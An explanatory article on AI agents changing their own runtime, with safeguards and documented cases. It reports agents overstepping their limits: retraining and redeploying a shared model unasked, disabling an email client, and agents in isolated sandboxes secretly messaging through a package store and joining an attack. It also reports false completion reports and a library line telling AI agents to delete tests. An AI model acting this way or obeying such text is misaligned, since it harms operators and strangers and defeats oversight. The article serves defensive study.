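# Safeguards against AI agents modifying their own tools and runtime

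## What an agent's runtime consists of and who can change it

An AI agent is a language model that repeatedly chooses an action and receives the result until it finishes the task or someone stops it. Coding agents such as OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code run commands, edit files and install software on an ordinary computer. A program called the harness, sometimes called scaffolding, builds the model's input, offers it tools and carries out the actions it chooses. The agent's runtime consists of the harness and the settings, libraries, operating system and model it depends on.

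Most of a runtime consists of files, and coding agents routinely edit files, so an agent can often change the software it runs on. Any such change, from editing one line in a settings file to replacing the model, counts as self-modification, whether or not anyone asked for it. Self-modification can make the agent cheaper to run or more capable, but it can also switch off a check, break the work of other agents or damage the record of what happened. Engineers constrain it with sandboxes, which enforce limits on what a process can read, write and reach over the network; software that the agent can read but not alter; separate privileges for the agent and for the programs that control it; checks before a change takes effect; and rollback, which restores an earlier version.

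The harness attracts changes because much depends on it. Gertler, Novelli and Floridi (2026), in *Towards Portable Specification of the Agent Harness*, cite a comparison in which one model produced 43 complete solutions on 169 programming tasks with the original harness, and 72 on the same tasks after a single package of changes to it. They also write that much of what an attacker can reach is in the harness, because it turns outside text into actions.

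### The agent loop

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes how Codex handles a request. The harness assembles a prompt from instructions, a list of available tools, a description of the sandbox and the current folder, and the user's message, then sends it to the model. The model returns either a final answer for the user or a request for a tool call, such as a command that lists the files in a directory. If the model requests a tool call, the harness runs it, appends the output to the prompt and sends the longer prompt to the model. The loop repeats until the model returns a final answer. A single turn of conversation can contain hundreds of tool calls.

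The model only produces text, and the harness carries out any action the text calls for, including changes to files. Codex resends the conversation with every request instead of relying on the model's servers to store it, so all the information the model has about its tools, permissions and task is in the text the harness has just assembled.

Much of that text comes from files and servers that can change. A configuration file in the user's home directory can specify the instruction file, the tool servers and the model's address. Tool servers, which are separate programs that offer tools through a common interface (the Model Context Protocol, or MCP), can change their list of tools in the middle of a conversation. Anyone who can modify these files or servers can alter what the model sees on a later call, or which model answers it.

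### The layers of the runtime

The outermost layer is the host: the physical machine, virtual machine or container in which everything else runs. The operating system runs on the host and decides what each process may read and write. According to OpenAI's account of its Windows sandbox, Codex runs by default with the permissions of a real user, so without further limits it could do everything that user can do. The sandbox restricts the agent's write scope, which is the set of files and services that its actions can change. OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* gives the default write scope on a user's own machine as the current project folder plus the temporary directories. Inside the project folder, `.git`, which holds the version history, stays read-only, as do the directories `.agents` and `.codex` where they exist. But the sandbox covers only the shell tool that comes with Codex. Bolin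 points out that tools from outside servers have to enforce their own limits, so the real write scope includes whatever those servers can change.

Shared libraries are packages of code that many programs import, and an agent's harness may import some of the same ones as the project the agent is working on. The cloud version of Codex installs a project's libraries in a setup phase with network access, then starts the agent offline by default. This keeps the agent from downloading new packages while it works, but does not by itself stop it from editing the packages already on disk.

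Gertler and colleagues divide the harness into eight components, including context and memory, tools, sandboxing, permissions and verification. They separate sandboxing from permissions because either can fail while the other holds. A process inside an intact sandbox can still delete work in its own folder, and approval rules cannot stop a process that has left its sandbox. *Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* (Bui, 2026) describes how OpenDev, an open-source harness, assembles an agent before the first prompt arrives. OpenDev searches three directories for skills (stored instructions for particular kinds of work), loads the definitions of helper agents, and then builds the main agent with the resulting list of tools. One of these directories is inside the project, so a file that someone adds there can become part of the next agent to start in that project.

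Tools range from functions built into the harness to short scripts in the project folder. Settings decide which tools are on, which commands need approval and which model is used. In its documentation for Claude Code, Anthropic lists a settings file for the user, one that a team shares through the project's repository, one for a single user in a single project, and one that an organisation imposes and the user's own files cannot override. The harness writes to some of these files itself. When a user approves a command and chooses not to be asked again, Claude Code records a standing permission in that user's file for the project. Anthropic also says that Claude Code, rather than the model, enforces the permission rules, while written instructions affect only what the model attempts.

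An agent's memory consists of notes that persist between sessions. *Self-Evolving Agent Harness* (2026) distinguishes editing the functions that manage memory from editing the stored entries that those functions interpret. An agent that cannot access the harness's code can usually still edit the entries, which can change its later behaviour.

The model is also a layer of the runtime. If a vendor serves it over the network, the agent can at most change which model the settings name. If an organisation hosts a model with openly available weights (the numbers that determine the model's behaviour), an agent with access to those weights, training tools and a way to deploy the result can replace the model that it and other agents run on. Irregular's *Agentic Self-Modification in Open-Weights Systems* reports experiments in which this happened.

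The last parts of the runtime are the programs that grade the agent's work and the logs that record it. Tests are commonly kept in the same repository as the code they check, where the agent can edit them. Shah and Kathrotia (2026) argue in *Harnesses That Improve Themselves* that grading scripts and logs belong in read-only storage outside the agent's sandbox, since an agent could otherwise pass a test by editing it. OpenAI's Codex can send a log of tool calls and approvals to an outside collector, but the user has to turn this export on.

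Defaults differ between products and installations. With Codex, Claude Code and ordinary package managers as the model, the usual arrangement is as follows.

| Layer | Who normally writes it | Can a typical coding agent write it? | When a change takes effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Host | Cloud provider or administrator | No | Next boot, or next build of the machine image |
| Operating system | Administrator, through updates | Not from inside a sandbox; yes with an administrator's account and no sandbox | Next start of the program concerned; next boot for the system's core |
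| Shared libraries | Outside maintainers; a developer or setup script installs them | Yes inside the project folder; elsewhere only with approval or without a sandbox | Next start of a program that imports them; next build on other machines |
| Harness | Its vendor or an in-house team | Rarely for a packaged product; yes if its source lies within the write scope | Next session; at once where the harness reloads parts while running |
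| Tools | Harness vendor, user, operators of tool servers | Yes for scripts in the project folder; no for built-in and remote tools | Next call for a script; next session or reload for the list of tools |
| Settings | User, team, organisation and the harness itself | Codex keeps `.codex` in the project read-only; Claude Code normally requires approval; no for an organisation's settings | In Claude Code, mostly within the running session; some keys at the next session |
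| Memory and skills | Agent, user, team | Usually yes for memory, by design; for skills it depends on the folder | Next time the harness loads them, often the next session |
| Model | Vendor, or the organisation that hosts it | No behind a vendor's service; yes with access to the weights and the means of deployment | Next call after the new model goes into service |
| Grader and log | Developers or evaluators | Often yes for tests in the project folder and local logs | Next test run; at once for a log |

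The approval requirement in the settings row has a gap. Anthropic's Claude Code never approves a write to a protected path automatically, except in a mode that skips permission prompts and in planning sessions where that mode is available. A user who chooses that mode for convenience also turns off the prompt that would appear before a change to the agent's own configuration.

A change to a file takes effect when a program next reads that file. Claude Code watches its settings files and applies most edits, including edits to permissions, to the session already running. Some harnesses can also reload their own code while running. *Self-Evolving Coding Agents* (2026) describes DeepSeek Harness, which treats its models, tools, skills, sandboxes and even the execution loop as plugins and can load revised code for them while the agent works. This avoids a restart. *A Programming Paradigm for Spatiotemporal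 Composability* (2026) argues that a harness that has to restart after every self-modification loses the state it held in memory and interrupts tasks in progress, but it also warns that carelessly replacing running code can silently break the modules that depend on it. Live reloading also removes a natural moment, provided by a restart, for someone to inspect a change before it takes effect.

Layers differ, too, in how easily a person can see a change and undo it. Tallam (2026), in *Layered Mutability*, proposes a score for this, the governance load g of a layer:

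g = μc(1 − r) / (o + ε)

Here μ is how often the layer changes, c how strongly it affects behaviour, r how reversible the change is and o how observable, each between 0 and 1; ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero. Files in which an agent describes its own character score 0.02, because anyone can compare two versions and restore the old one. Memory scores 0.61 and the model's weights 0.90. Tallam chose the inputs by judgement, as illustrations, so the scores are not measurements. The ordering is plausible without them, because a reviewer can read a stored note and still not know how much it will influence the next decision.

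### Why ordinary editing tools are enough

An agent can modify its own harness without a special feature for doing so. *Exo* (Krentsel, Ratnasamy and colleagues, 2026) gives two reasons. The harness is code in files, so the agent can read and edit it like any other code. Revising the harness also takes only actions that the agent already uses for its tasks: reading source, editing it, running tests and asking for the new version to start. Withholding a dedicated self-editing tool therefore changes little as long as the agent's general editing tool can reach the harness files.

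Exo, the runtime that Krentsel and colleagues built, makes deliberate use of this by placing the harness's source inside the agent's sandbox. Their notation helps to show what separates a safe edit from a live one. They write the state of the system at step t as

s_t = (d_t, e_t, π_t)

where d_t is durable data such as history and memory, e_t is the contents of the sandbox, including files, libraries and running processes, and π_t is the harness code and configuration now in force. A protected mechanism K, which the agent cannot edit, turns the current state and the agent's chosen action a_t into the next state: s_{t+1} = K(s_t, a_t). When the agent edits a copy of its harness in the sandbox, only e changes. The new version enters π when K puts it there.

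Many simpler set-ups lack this separation. If a harness starts directly from a folder the agent can write to, the next session will run the files as the agent edited them. A faulty edit can then disable both the agent and the logic it would use to find the fault, so the agent may be unable to repair its mistake. Krentsel and colleagues call this problem fate-sharing.

Exo divides the runtime into a layer the agent may edit and a protected layer it has no authority to change. This division takes some engineering. The core runtime, which includes the protected mechanisms, has about 20,000 lines of code, while the editable policy the agent starts with has about 1,000.

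### Three origins of a change

Some changes come from systems designed to improve themselves. Shah and Kathrotia describe a cycle in which a system runs its harness on a set of development tasks, diagnoses recurring failures, proposes patches to the code, validates them on other tasks and deploys those that pass. In such a cycle, someone has decided beforehand which parts may change and what counts as an improvement.

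Other changes begin as an unrequested fix or workaround. People tend to give agents an outcome ("make the report run again") and leave the method open. If changing a library, a permission or a test is the quickest way to get that outcome, the agent may do it, and nobody will have considered in advance whether that part of the runtime was in scope. In Irregular's experiments, the task was to correct an application's wrong answers, with no mention of training a model.

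An attacker can also plant the instruction through prompt injection. Agents read web pages, documents and code from strangers, and the harness places this text in the same prompt as the user's request, where the model may follow a sentence in it as though the user had written it. The attacker needs no access to the runtime, because the agent makes the edit with its own permissions. *SoK* (2026), a survey of the attack surface of agents, concludes that all such content must be treated as hostile.

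All three cases look the same on disk, where the agent's process has changed a file. A limit on what the agent can write works the same way in each. Krentsel and colleagues make this point about Exo, whose protections hold however the agent chooses its edits. Instructions to the model are a weaker safeguard here, because an injected instruction competes with them directly and a well-meant workaround may not appear to violate them.

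Small changes can also add up, a pattern Gertler and colleagues call progressive envelope degradation, where the envelope is the harness. They imagine an agent that edits a test to accept incomplete output, then gives a new tool write access, and finally removes the approval requirement for that tool. A reviewer who saw only one of these edits might approve it.

### An invented example: the date library

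In a hypothetical example, a company runs three agents on one machine. Agent A prepares a weekly sales report, agent B writes invoices, and agent C sends payment reminders. All three import the same small library for reading dates, which is stored in a folder that each of them can write to.

The sales report fails because a new supplier writes dates with the day first. The library reads dates with the month first, so it stops at "25/03/2026". Agent A, instructed to repair the report, changes the library's default to day first and runs the report's test, which passes.

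B starts a fresh process for each batch of invoices, so it runs the new code that evening. Its orders come from a system that writes the month first, so the new code reads "04/03/2026", meaning 3 April, as 4 March. Both are valid dates, so no error appears, and an invoice payable within thirty days falls due on 3 April instead of 3 May. C has been running since Monday and keeps the old code in memory until its next restart. For a few days, B and C calculate different due dates for the same customer.

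Agent A did what its user asked, and no attacker was involved. The library's function kept its name and inputs, so every program that imported it still ran. *Self-Evolving Agent Harness* describes how, in general, fixed interfaces make it easy to replace a part and check it locally, but changed outputs or shared state can spread a fault well beyond the edited part.

### Least privilege, trust boundaries and the trusted computing base

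Least privilege is the rule that a program should have only the permissions it needs for its stated function. Under that rule, A would have had write access to the report's folder and read access to the library. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (2025) explains why agents seldom work this way. Conventional access control assumes that a program has a known function and a developer who can write a policy for it. An agent's function is set by a user who describes it in ordinary language and may know nothing about security, and the agent typically has access to all its tools, whether or not the task requires them.

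A trust boundary is a point where data or requests pass from a less trusted part of a system to a more trusted one, and so should be checked. *SoK* identifies one boundary between the model's output and the programs that execute it, and another where outside content enters the prompt. The example lacks a third, between A's workspace and the code that B and C depend on.

The trusted computing base is the set of parts that must work correctly for a protection to hold. *Agent libOS* (2026), which presents a runtime for agents that generate some of their own software, includes in this base the runtime's managers, the Python interpreter, the storage system, the host's operating system and the human operator when granting an approval. It excludes skills, code that the agent generates, the model's output and the contents of repositories, and the runtime does not rely on any of them to enforce a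 rule.

Authors disagree about whether to trust the model. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) treats it as an untrusted component, so that a security argument holds whichever model is running. *SoK* also treats the model's output as untrusted, but it includes the weights and the system prompt in the trusted base because tampering with them would undermine the system. These positions are compatible, since no protection should depend on the model behaving well, and the weights still need protection against unauthorised edits.

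The agent must not be able to write to any part of the trusted computing base, or it can weaken a protection by editing something the protection relies on. This is hard to verify for interpreters and libraries, because they look like ordinary project software and controls may use them too. If B's harness used the date library to decide whether a human approval had expired, the library would be part of the trusted computing base for that approval rule, and A's repair to a sales report could change how long B's permissions last.

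## Why agents change their own tools: documented cases

The most detailed records of agents changing their own tools come from research systems designed to do this. The designers kept and tested successive versions, so the records show what agents edit when asked for improvements but not told what to change. Records of unrequested changes are less detailed, and most of them also come from experiments.

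### The Darwin Gödel Machine

Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, a theoretical design from the 2000s, would rewrite its own code only after proving that the rewrite was beneficial. For real software such proofs are out of reach. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, replaced the proof with a test. Their system starts with one simple coding agent that has two tools, one for running shell commands and one for viewing and editing files. It then repeats a loop:

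1. A fixed program picks a parent from an archive of earlier agents. An agent's chances rise with its test score and fall with the number of working descendants it already has.
2. The parent analyses the logs of its own test run and proposes one new feature.
3. The parent receives this proposal as an ordinary programming task and carries it out on its own code, which produces a new agent.
4. The new agent attempts ten benchmark tasks, then 50 more if it passes that first stage.
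5. If the new agent runs and can still edit code, it joins the archive. The program discards it otherwise.

After 80 rounds, the share of tasks solved had risen from 20.0% to 50.0% on SWE-bench, a set of repair tasks from Python projects, and from 14.2% to 30.7% on Polyglot, which covers several programming languages. These scores are now out of date. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from 2024, made all the edits, and Zhang and colleagues thought it likely that SWE-bench was in the models' training data. Nobody retrained a model during the runs, so the gains came from the harness.

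The first agent could only view or replace whole files. Its descendants added the ability to view specific lines and replace a single passage. They also made several attempts at a task and used another model call to choose the best one. These changes also helped Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which had not been used to develop them. It solved 19.0% of 200 SWE-bench tasks with the original harness and 59.5% with the evolved one.

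Some edits made the agent worse. In the lineage of the best SWE-bench agent, scores twice fell below a parent's before recovering. In a comparison run without the archive, where each agent could build only on the latest working version, a poor edit made later improvement harder. When the original agent made all the edits, scores rose early and then levelled off.

The agents could not edit the program that chose parents and maintained the archive, so the system had a small protected layer, as Exo does. The agents also ran in sandboxes with time limits. Zhang and colleagues found no evidence of harmful behaviour, but they warn that edits chosen only for a benchmark score could introduce vulnerabilities that the benchmark does not measure, and that the loop could amplify them over generations.

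Agents differ in when they edit themselves. *A Self-Improving Coding Agent* (2025) describes a single agent that edits its own code between test runs. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026), a survey, describes Live-SWE-Agent, which changes its own tools while working on a task.

### Hyperagents: editing the improvement procedure

The Darwin Gödel Machine could not change the step that turns test results into an instruction for the next edit. Its designers had written that step by hand, for programming. They also relied on self-editing being a programming task, so that an agent that gets better at programming should also get better at editing itself. Improvement at an unrelated task, such as writing poetry, would not have this benefit.

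*Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao et al., 2026) made the improvement procedure editable too. A hyperagent is one program containing a task agent, which solves the task, and a meta agent, which edits agents. The meta agent receives the location of the code, earlier results and the number of rounds left, and may modify any of the code, including its own.

This brought no clear advantage in programming. Over five runs, the median score on the full Polyglot benchmark rose from 8.4% to 26.7%, a gain similar to the Darwin Gödel Machine's. The benefit appeared instead in predicting whether a conference had accepted a research paper and in writing reward functions, the formulas that score a simulated four-legged robot's movements while it learns.

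| Median test score | Paper review | Robot rewards |
|---|---|---|
| First agent | 0.0 | 0.060 |
| Darwin Gödel Machine, original | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Darwin Gödel Machine, adapted by hand to the field | 0.590 | 0.348 |
| Hyperagents with the meta agent frozen | 0.0 | 0.213 |
| Hyperagents | 0.710 | 0.372 |
| Existing human-designed solution | 0.630 | 0.348 |

The gain in paper review looks larger than it was because the first agent scored zero for answering in the wrong format, so part of the improvement was learning how to submit an answer. The human-designed reviewer's score of 0.630 is a better comparison, and it lies within the confidence interval for hyperagents (0.590 to 0.750). Hyperagents' lead over the hand-adapted Darwin Gödel Machine was not statistically significant in either field.

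A transfer test gives better evidence that the meta agents themselves had improved. Zhang and colleagues took hyperagents from the review and robotics runs, froze their meta agents, and gave them 50 rounds to build a grader for Olympiad-level mathematics solutions. They measured

imp@k = (test score of the best agent produced in k rounds) − (test score of the starting agent)

The median imp@50 was 0.0 for the original meta agent and 0.630 for the transferred hyperagents. Nearly all the benefit came from the transferred meta agent, which writes the edits. Transferring only the meta agent gave 0.620, and transferring only the task agent gave 0.100.

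During the earlier runs, the meta agents had added their own code to track scores across generations, along with a persistent memory of conclusions and plans. According to one memory entry, generation 66 accepted 94% of papers and reached only 52% accuracy, compared with 61% for generation 64, because of an overcorrection in generation 65. Such a memory is useful, but it is also shared state, because later agents load it and act on it.

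In the main experiments, the hyperagents could not alter how the outer program selected or scored them. They ran in containers with a restricted workspace and no general network access, and never had access to the final test tasks. Zhang and colleagues point out that an agent could still game the training tasks.

Another team, from the University of Virginia, Microsoft Research and Tsinghua University, measured a smaller gain, according to Xataka's *Los agentes de IA están aprendiendo a mejorar su propio software*. On 166 programming tasks not used in the improvement process, the first agent solved about 16% and the selected hyperagents solved a median of about 22%. The figure rose to almost 30% when the team added a predictor that prompted a second look at risky edits. One edit broke the program by leaving some instructions outside their quotation marks. The agent had noticed the problem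 but ran out of tool calls before fixing it.

*Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Wen, 2026), a survey, finds that self-improving AI systems can keep useful changes and, in limited settings, improve how they produce later ones. It finds no proof yet of unrestricted or reliably accelerating self-improvement.

### A model that edits its own weights on request

The Darwin Gödel Machine and hyperagents did not change the underlying model. In November 2026, Jiajun Fan, Ge Liu and nine co-authors published *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights*, in which a freely available model with 27 billion weights edited some of its own weights directly. The model received its weights, graded answers to practice mathematics problems, and a Python workspace with the training tools turned off. It could test an edit by running itself up to 20 times, then submit or withdraw it.

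In eight sessions under one version of the procedure, an AI model submitted an edit to its own weights in three and withdrew in five, as The Rio Times reported in *Preprint Says AI Model Rewrote Own Weights* (2026). The best edit raised accuracy on 490 unseen problems from 57.2% to 63.8%. Another raised it by 4.0 points, and the third by 0.5, which was not significant. Each session began with the original weights, so the gains did not accumulate. Three smaller versions of the model either made no edit or broke themselves. The tests covered one model family and only mathematics, and The Rio Times had found no independent replication ten days after the preprint appeared. In the preprint, Fan, Liu and their co-authors ask for a person to approve every self-made model.

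### Irregular's test: replacing a model without being asked

Irregular, an AI testing lab, published its experiments on 16 September 2026. One instance of an open-weights model ran a coding agent, and a separate instance, loaded from the same stored weights, ran an application that the agent had to maintain. Collins (2026), in *Irregular AI lab spots agents switching models without humans instruction*, identifies the model as one of the Qwen models from the Chinese company Alibaba.

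The application translated plain-language requests into kelp, a query language that Irregular invented for the test. It initially got none of the held-out queries right. Irregular told the agent that users were receiving incorrect outputs and asked it to make the system handle their queries correctly. The instruction did not mention training, weights or deployment. The agent had full shell access and could reach the application's code, evaluation tools, training tools, the model's weights and the means of deploying a new model.

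The agent traced the errors to the shared model. It fine-tuned the model (trained it further on a chosen set of examples) and replaced the deployed version with the result. The application then ran on the new model, as would every later instance of the coding agent.

Training can also unintentionally store information in a model. Collins reports that the retrained model could reproduce three of six values planted for the experiment, and Irregular says the model could do this without access to the original source. After such an update, deleting or restricting access to the source file would no longer keep the information private.

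Irregular also found that agents were more likely to propose fine-tuning when they had access to training tools and weights, and less likely when there was a clear fix within the application. Capable models proposed fine-tuning even when nothing in the task or the repository suggested it, although they completed the whole update less reliably.

The test's design favours a repair to the model, because no model could have learned an invented language beforehand and training is a standard way to teach a model something new. The agent could have changed the surrounding software instead, for example by adding kelp's rules to the application's prompt, but the repair would have been much smaller and more obvious if the application had failed on only one type of query. The result is therefore good evidence that an ordinary maintenance request can end in a new model, but weaker evidence about how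 agents behave when the software around the model is at fault.

The agent also did not break an explicit rule. Fine-tuning a model that gives wrong answers and deploying the improved version are both normal engineering decisions. Irregular is concerned that together they made a lasting change, which nobody had separately authorised, to every service using the model.

### "Agents of Chaos": disabling an email client

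*Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026) studied six agents in a setting closer to daily use. The agents ran on OpenClaw, an open-source program that connects a model to memory, tools, schedules and messaging. Four used Kimi K2.5, an open-weights model, and two used Claude Opus 4.6. Each ran around the clock on its own virtual machine, with an email account and access to the chat service Discord. For two weeks, twenty researchers made harmless and hostile requests and tried to make the agents fail.

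The agents could run any shell command, in some cases with administrator rights, and edit any file in their workspace. Those files included their own operating instructions, which OpenClaw inserts into the prompt at every turn.

In one case, an agent faced a conflict over keeping sensitive information confidential. It had no tool for deleting an email, so it disabled its email client entirely, and it did not reliably check whether the information was gone. Shapira and colleagues cite this as a failure of proportion, in which an agent removes its own ability to act and still misses the goal. They also found several cases in which agents reported a task as complete when the system's state contradicted the report, so an agent's account of its own change is poor evidence that the change worked.

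The same agents showed little initiative in other respects. OpenClaw let them act every 30 minutes without a new message, but they very rarely used these turns to pursue a plan and usually asked their owners for detailed instructions. Faults in the scheduling software may explain part of this. Agents sometimes got past an obstacle by installing a package or writing a small script, but most needed human help to set up their own tools. Some of the researchers' attempts to cause harm failed, including one in which an agent kept to the permitted programming interface instead of modifying the data files directly.

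### Experiments and ordinary use

The cases differ in what people asked for and what the agents could reach.

| Case | Setting | Model | Request | Permissions | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Darwin Gödel Machine (Zhang and colleagues, 2025) | Experiment that asked for self-modification | Claude 3.5 Sonnet for the edits | Add a proposed feature to the agent's own code | The agent's own Python code, in a sandbox | Editing tool and workflow |
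| Hyperagents (Zhang and colleagues, 2026) | Experiment that asked for self-modification | Closed models, not retrained | Modify any part of the code | Task agent and meta agent, in a container | Prompts, score tracking, memory |
| *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights* | Experiment that asked for self-modification | Open model with 27 billion weights | Improve accuracy in mathematics by editing weights | Its own weights; no training tools or internet | Some of the weights |
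| Irregular | Experiment that asked for an outcome and left room for broad repair | Qwen | Make the application handle queries correctly | Full shell, weights, training tools, deployment | The model shared by the application and the agent |
| *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira and colleagues) | Live trial with testers who tried to cause failures | Kimi K2.5 or Claude Opus 4.6, depending on the agent | Keep sensitive information confidential | Unrestricted shell; administrator's rights for some agents | Email client disabled |

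None of these cases is a sample of ordinary use. The OpenAI agents that broke into the AI model host Hugging Face in July 2026 were also being evaluated. Shapira and colleagues came closest to everyday conditions, but their testers were looking for failures and needed only one example to show that a failure is possible.

*Meta's Hyperagents & Self-Correcting Agents*, by jdsemrau, describes a case from everyday work. An agent that could run tests but could not read the code reported that one of its tools was giving wrong results. The author then used a coding agent with access to the code, which found that a financial formula counted the invested capital twice, corrected it and reran the calculation. The author calls this self-modification without human intervention, but the account also says that a person received the first agent's report and passed the problem on. This single anecdote is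 mainly useful as an example of an agent that lacked write access and reported a fault where another agent might have edited the tool.

A collection of cases cannot show how often agents change their own runtime. Calculating a rate requires knowing how many sessions there were in which an agent could have done so, including the uneventful ones nobody wrote about. Without that number, even 290 reports of agents misusing files don't give a rate. The results of two weeks of hostile testing and a maintenance task built around an unknown language also can't be added together, because the two differ too much.

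### Ambiguous tasks, wide write scope and reward for finishing

Agents in systems built to improve themselves edit their own tools because the designers asked them to and selected the agents that scored well. Unrequested changes have several possible explanations, and more than one can apply.

One explanation is that the task was ambiguous. Irregular's instruction could be read to include replacing the model. A clear fix within the application made fine-tuning less likely, which fits this explanation because such a fix makes one method stand out. Ambiguity explains the email case less well, because even an agent that knew exactly which information to protect would still have had to judge whether losing its email was acceptable.

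An agent with wide write access can make drastic changes. In Irregular's experiments, access to weights and training tools also made agents more likely to propose fine-tuning. The agents may have planned with the tools they had, or they may have taken the training tools as a hint about how their users expected them to solve the problem. In either case, removing access that a task does not need should reduce both attempted and successful changes.

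The email case complicates this advice. The agent could shut down a whole email client but could not delete one message, so its permissions were both too broad and too narrow. Removing its shell access would have prevented the damage but left the original request unmet. Giving it a tool for deleting a single email would have removed its reason for the larger step. Irregular's result supports this, because there too a smaller adequate repair made the larger one less likely.

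The effect of rewarding completion is harder to assess. A model trained with rewards for completing tasks may learn to take a drastic step rather than admit it is stuck. The false reports of completion in *Agents of Chaos* are consistent with this, but an agent that never checked its work would also produce them. The same agents often stopped to ask for instructions, which would be unexpected if they had a strong drive to finish. In the weight-editing study, the model was allowed to withdraw an edit and did so in five of eight sessions. The study had no comparison group without that option, so the result shows only that the model would use it. A direct test would give the same agents the same faulty system, tell half of them that reporting an unsolved problem counts as success, and compare how far each group goes in changing its own runtime.

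An operator who runs someone else's model cannot control how its developer trained it and can only partly remove ambiguity from a request, but write scope is easier to control. If Irregular's agent had lacked permission to deploy a new model, it could still have proposed and even trained a replacement, but the application and later agents would have kept running on the old one.

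## How one change reaches other agents and later sessions

An agent's change to its own runtime spreads only when the agent writes to shared state and another process loads what it wrote, which can happen months later. Shared state is anything that one agent can write and another agent, or a later session of the same agent, will load. It can include a model. In Irregular's experiments, an agent retrained a model, which also removed a learned refusal for every service and agent that ran on that model.

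### Libraries, caches and machine images

A change spreads most directly through an imported library. Each program that imports the library picks up an edit to its files the next time the program starts, so a program that runs for weeks can keep using the old code until it restarts.

An altered package can also spread through a cache. Package managers, the programs that download and install libraries, keep a local cache of what they have downloaded. Many organisations also run a server that holds copies of public packages for all their machines. If an altered package gets into either one, the next installation that requests that package and version can load it. Deleting and reinstalling a project may not help, because the package manager can fetch the altered copy from the cache. Some package managers also save disk space by linking every project to a single stored copy of each file, so an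 agent that edits such a file in its own project may be editing it for all the others.

A machine image is a saved copy of a machine's disk that an organisation uses to start more machines. If the disk contains an unnoticed edit when the image is saved, every machine started from that image will have the edit too, even if the original machine is later corrected.

### The date library, hour by hour

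In the invented example of the date library, suppose that agent A switches the default from month first to day first on Wednesday 8 April 2026. Through the shared folder, the change reaches B, which writes invoices, and C, which sends payment reminders, like this:

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| Wednesday 14:10 | A saves the edit. The sales report's test passes two minutes later. |
| Wednesday 18:00 | B starts its evening batch and loads the new code. It reads an order dated 04/03/2026, meaning 3 April, as 4 March, and prints a due date of 3 April, which has already passed. C still has the old code in memory and calculates 3 May. |
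| Saturday 02:00 | The machine restarts to install updates, and C loads the new code. |
| Saturday 09:00 | C sends the customer a reminder about an invoice that is not really due for another three weeks. |
| Monday 18:00 | B reaches an order dated 04/13/2026. There is no thirteenth month, so the library stops with an error. |

The first error appears five days after the edit, because every date from 1 to 12 April is valid with the day and month in either order. The error appears in B, which made no change, and a developer who looks only at B's code will find nothing wrong.

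The same edit can also travel in a machine image:

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| Wednesday 23:00 | A weekly job saves an image of the machine, including the edited library. |
| Thursday 09:00 | The company starts two more machines from the image for a new branch. Each runs its own A, B and C, and all six new agents load the edited code at once. |
| Monday 19:30 | After the error, a developer restores the original library on all three machines and restarts the agents. |
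| Tuesday 09:00 | The company starts a fourth machine from Wednesday's image, and three more agents load the edited code. |

No agent writes to shared state after Wednesday afternoon, but the company's own routine spreads the edit to nine more agents, three of them after the repair.

### Settings files and memory

When an agent edits a settings file in a shared repository and commits the change, each colleague's harness loads the new settings after they next update their copy. If those settings allow a command to run without approval, that permission can take effect on the machines of people who never saw the original prompt.

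The package worms of 2026 used the settings files of coding assistants to persist. A package worm is malicious software that copies itself from machine to machine inside libraries that developers install. The worm's addition to the settings could remain after a developer removed the infected library, and the harness would read it again when a new session started. If the developer had shared the altered file through the repository, it could also reach colleagues who had never installed the library.

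A change can reach an agent's later sessions through its memory, and other agents through shared notes. Shah and Kathrotia warn that instructions planted in workspace notes, cached rules or tool settings carry over into future tasks. They recommend treating saved memory as untrusted input and recording where each entry came from.

Memory can also go wrong by accident. *Silent Corruption* (Bob, 2026) describes a save that replaced 248 lines of strategic notes with one bullet point. It caused no error message, but it broke three systems that depended on the notes, and nobody noticed for hours. A later session can't distinguish a deleted note from one that never existed. Bob is an AI agent with its own blog, so the account is weak evidence of what happened, but the mechanism is plausible.

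The archive of earlier versions in a self-improving system is also a kind of memory. Shah and Kathrotia point out that its test scores become outdated when developers tighten the safety rules. Unless someone retests the old versions, an unsafe one can stay in the archive, and later versions can descend from it.

### Public registries

A change can reach strangers through public registries such as PyPI, which serves Python packages. Publishing a new version is the write, and any installation or update that accepts that version is the load. The publisher usually can neither know in advance who will install the package nor recall the copies afterwards.

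An AI model has already spread code to other systems through a public package registry. Anthropic disclosed in July 2026 that its models had breached three real organisations during misconfigured evaluations (Anadolu Agency, 2026, *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*). One of the models, Claude Mythos 5, made a malicious package available on PyPI, and the package ran on 15 systems. That figure measures the reach of a single write, but it does not show that any of those systems passed the change on.

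A published library can also influence agents through text. *A Java library just tried to trick AI coding agents* (Jacobs) describes version 1.10.0 of jqwik, a Java testing library. Its developer Johannes Link, an opponent of generative AI, had added a line to its output telling AI agents to delete jqwik tests and code. People watching the output in a terminal could not see the line, but an agent could receive it just by running a project's tests. According to Ramon Batllet, the developer who reported the problem, Anthropic's Claude recognised the instruction and ignored it. Batllet warned that a less robust agent might have obeyed.

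### Isolated agents with one package store

In July 2026, OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents on a set of cybersecurity tasks. It ran them in separate sandboxes, intending to isolate them fully from one another. But they all installed software through the same package store, which was not designed to keep its users' activity apart.

Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) reconstructed what happened next in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, written for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. Some agents discovered that they could leave messages for one another in the store, using only the permissions they had for installing packages. More than 50 agents joined within a few hours of the first message on the main board. By 13 July, after five days, roughly 1,200 agents had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files there, and about 700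 of them had taken part in the attack on Hugging Face.

The store also connected earlier sessions with later ones. About ten hours after the board began, a newly arrived agent received a file of research from the agent that had started the board. More agents joined as OpenAI launched further batches on 10 and 11 July. According to an investigator's account, *the hugging face attack surprised me*, these agents had set up another board five hours before the main one, using a different weakness in the same store. Closing one channel would therefore not have isolated them.

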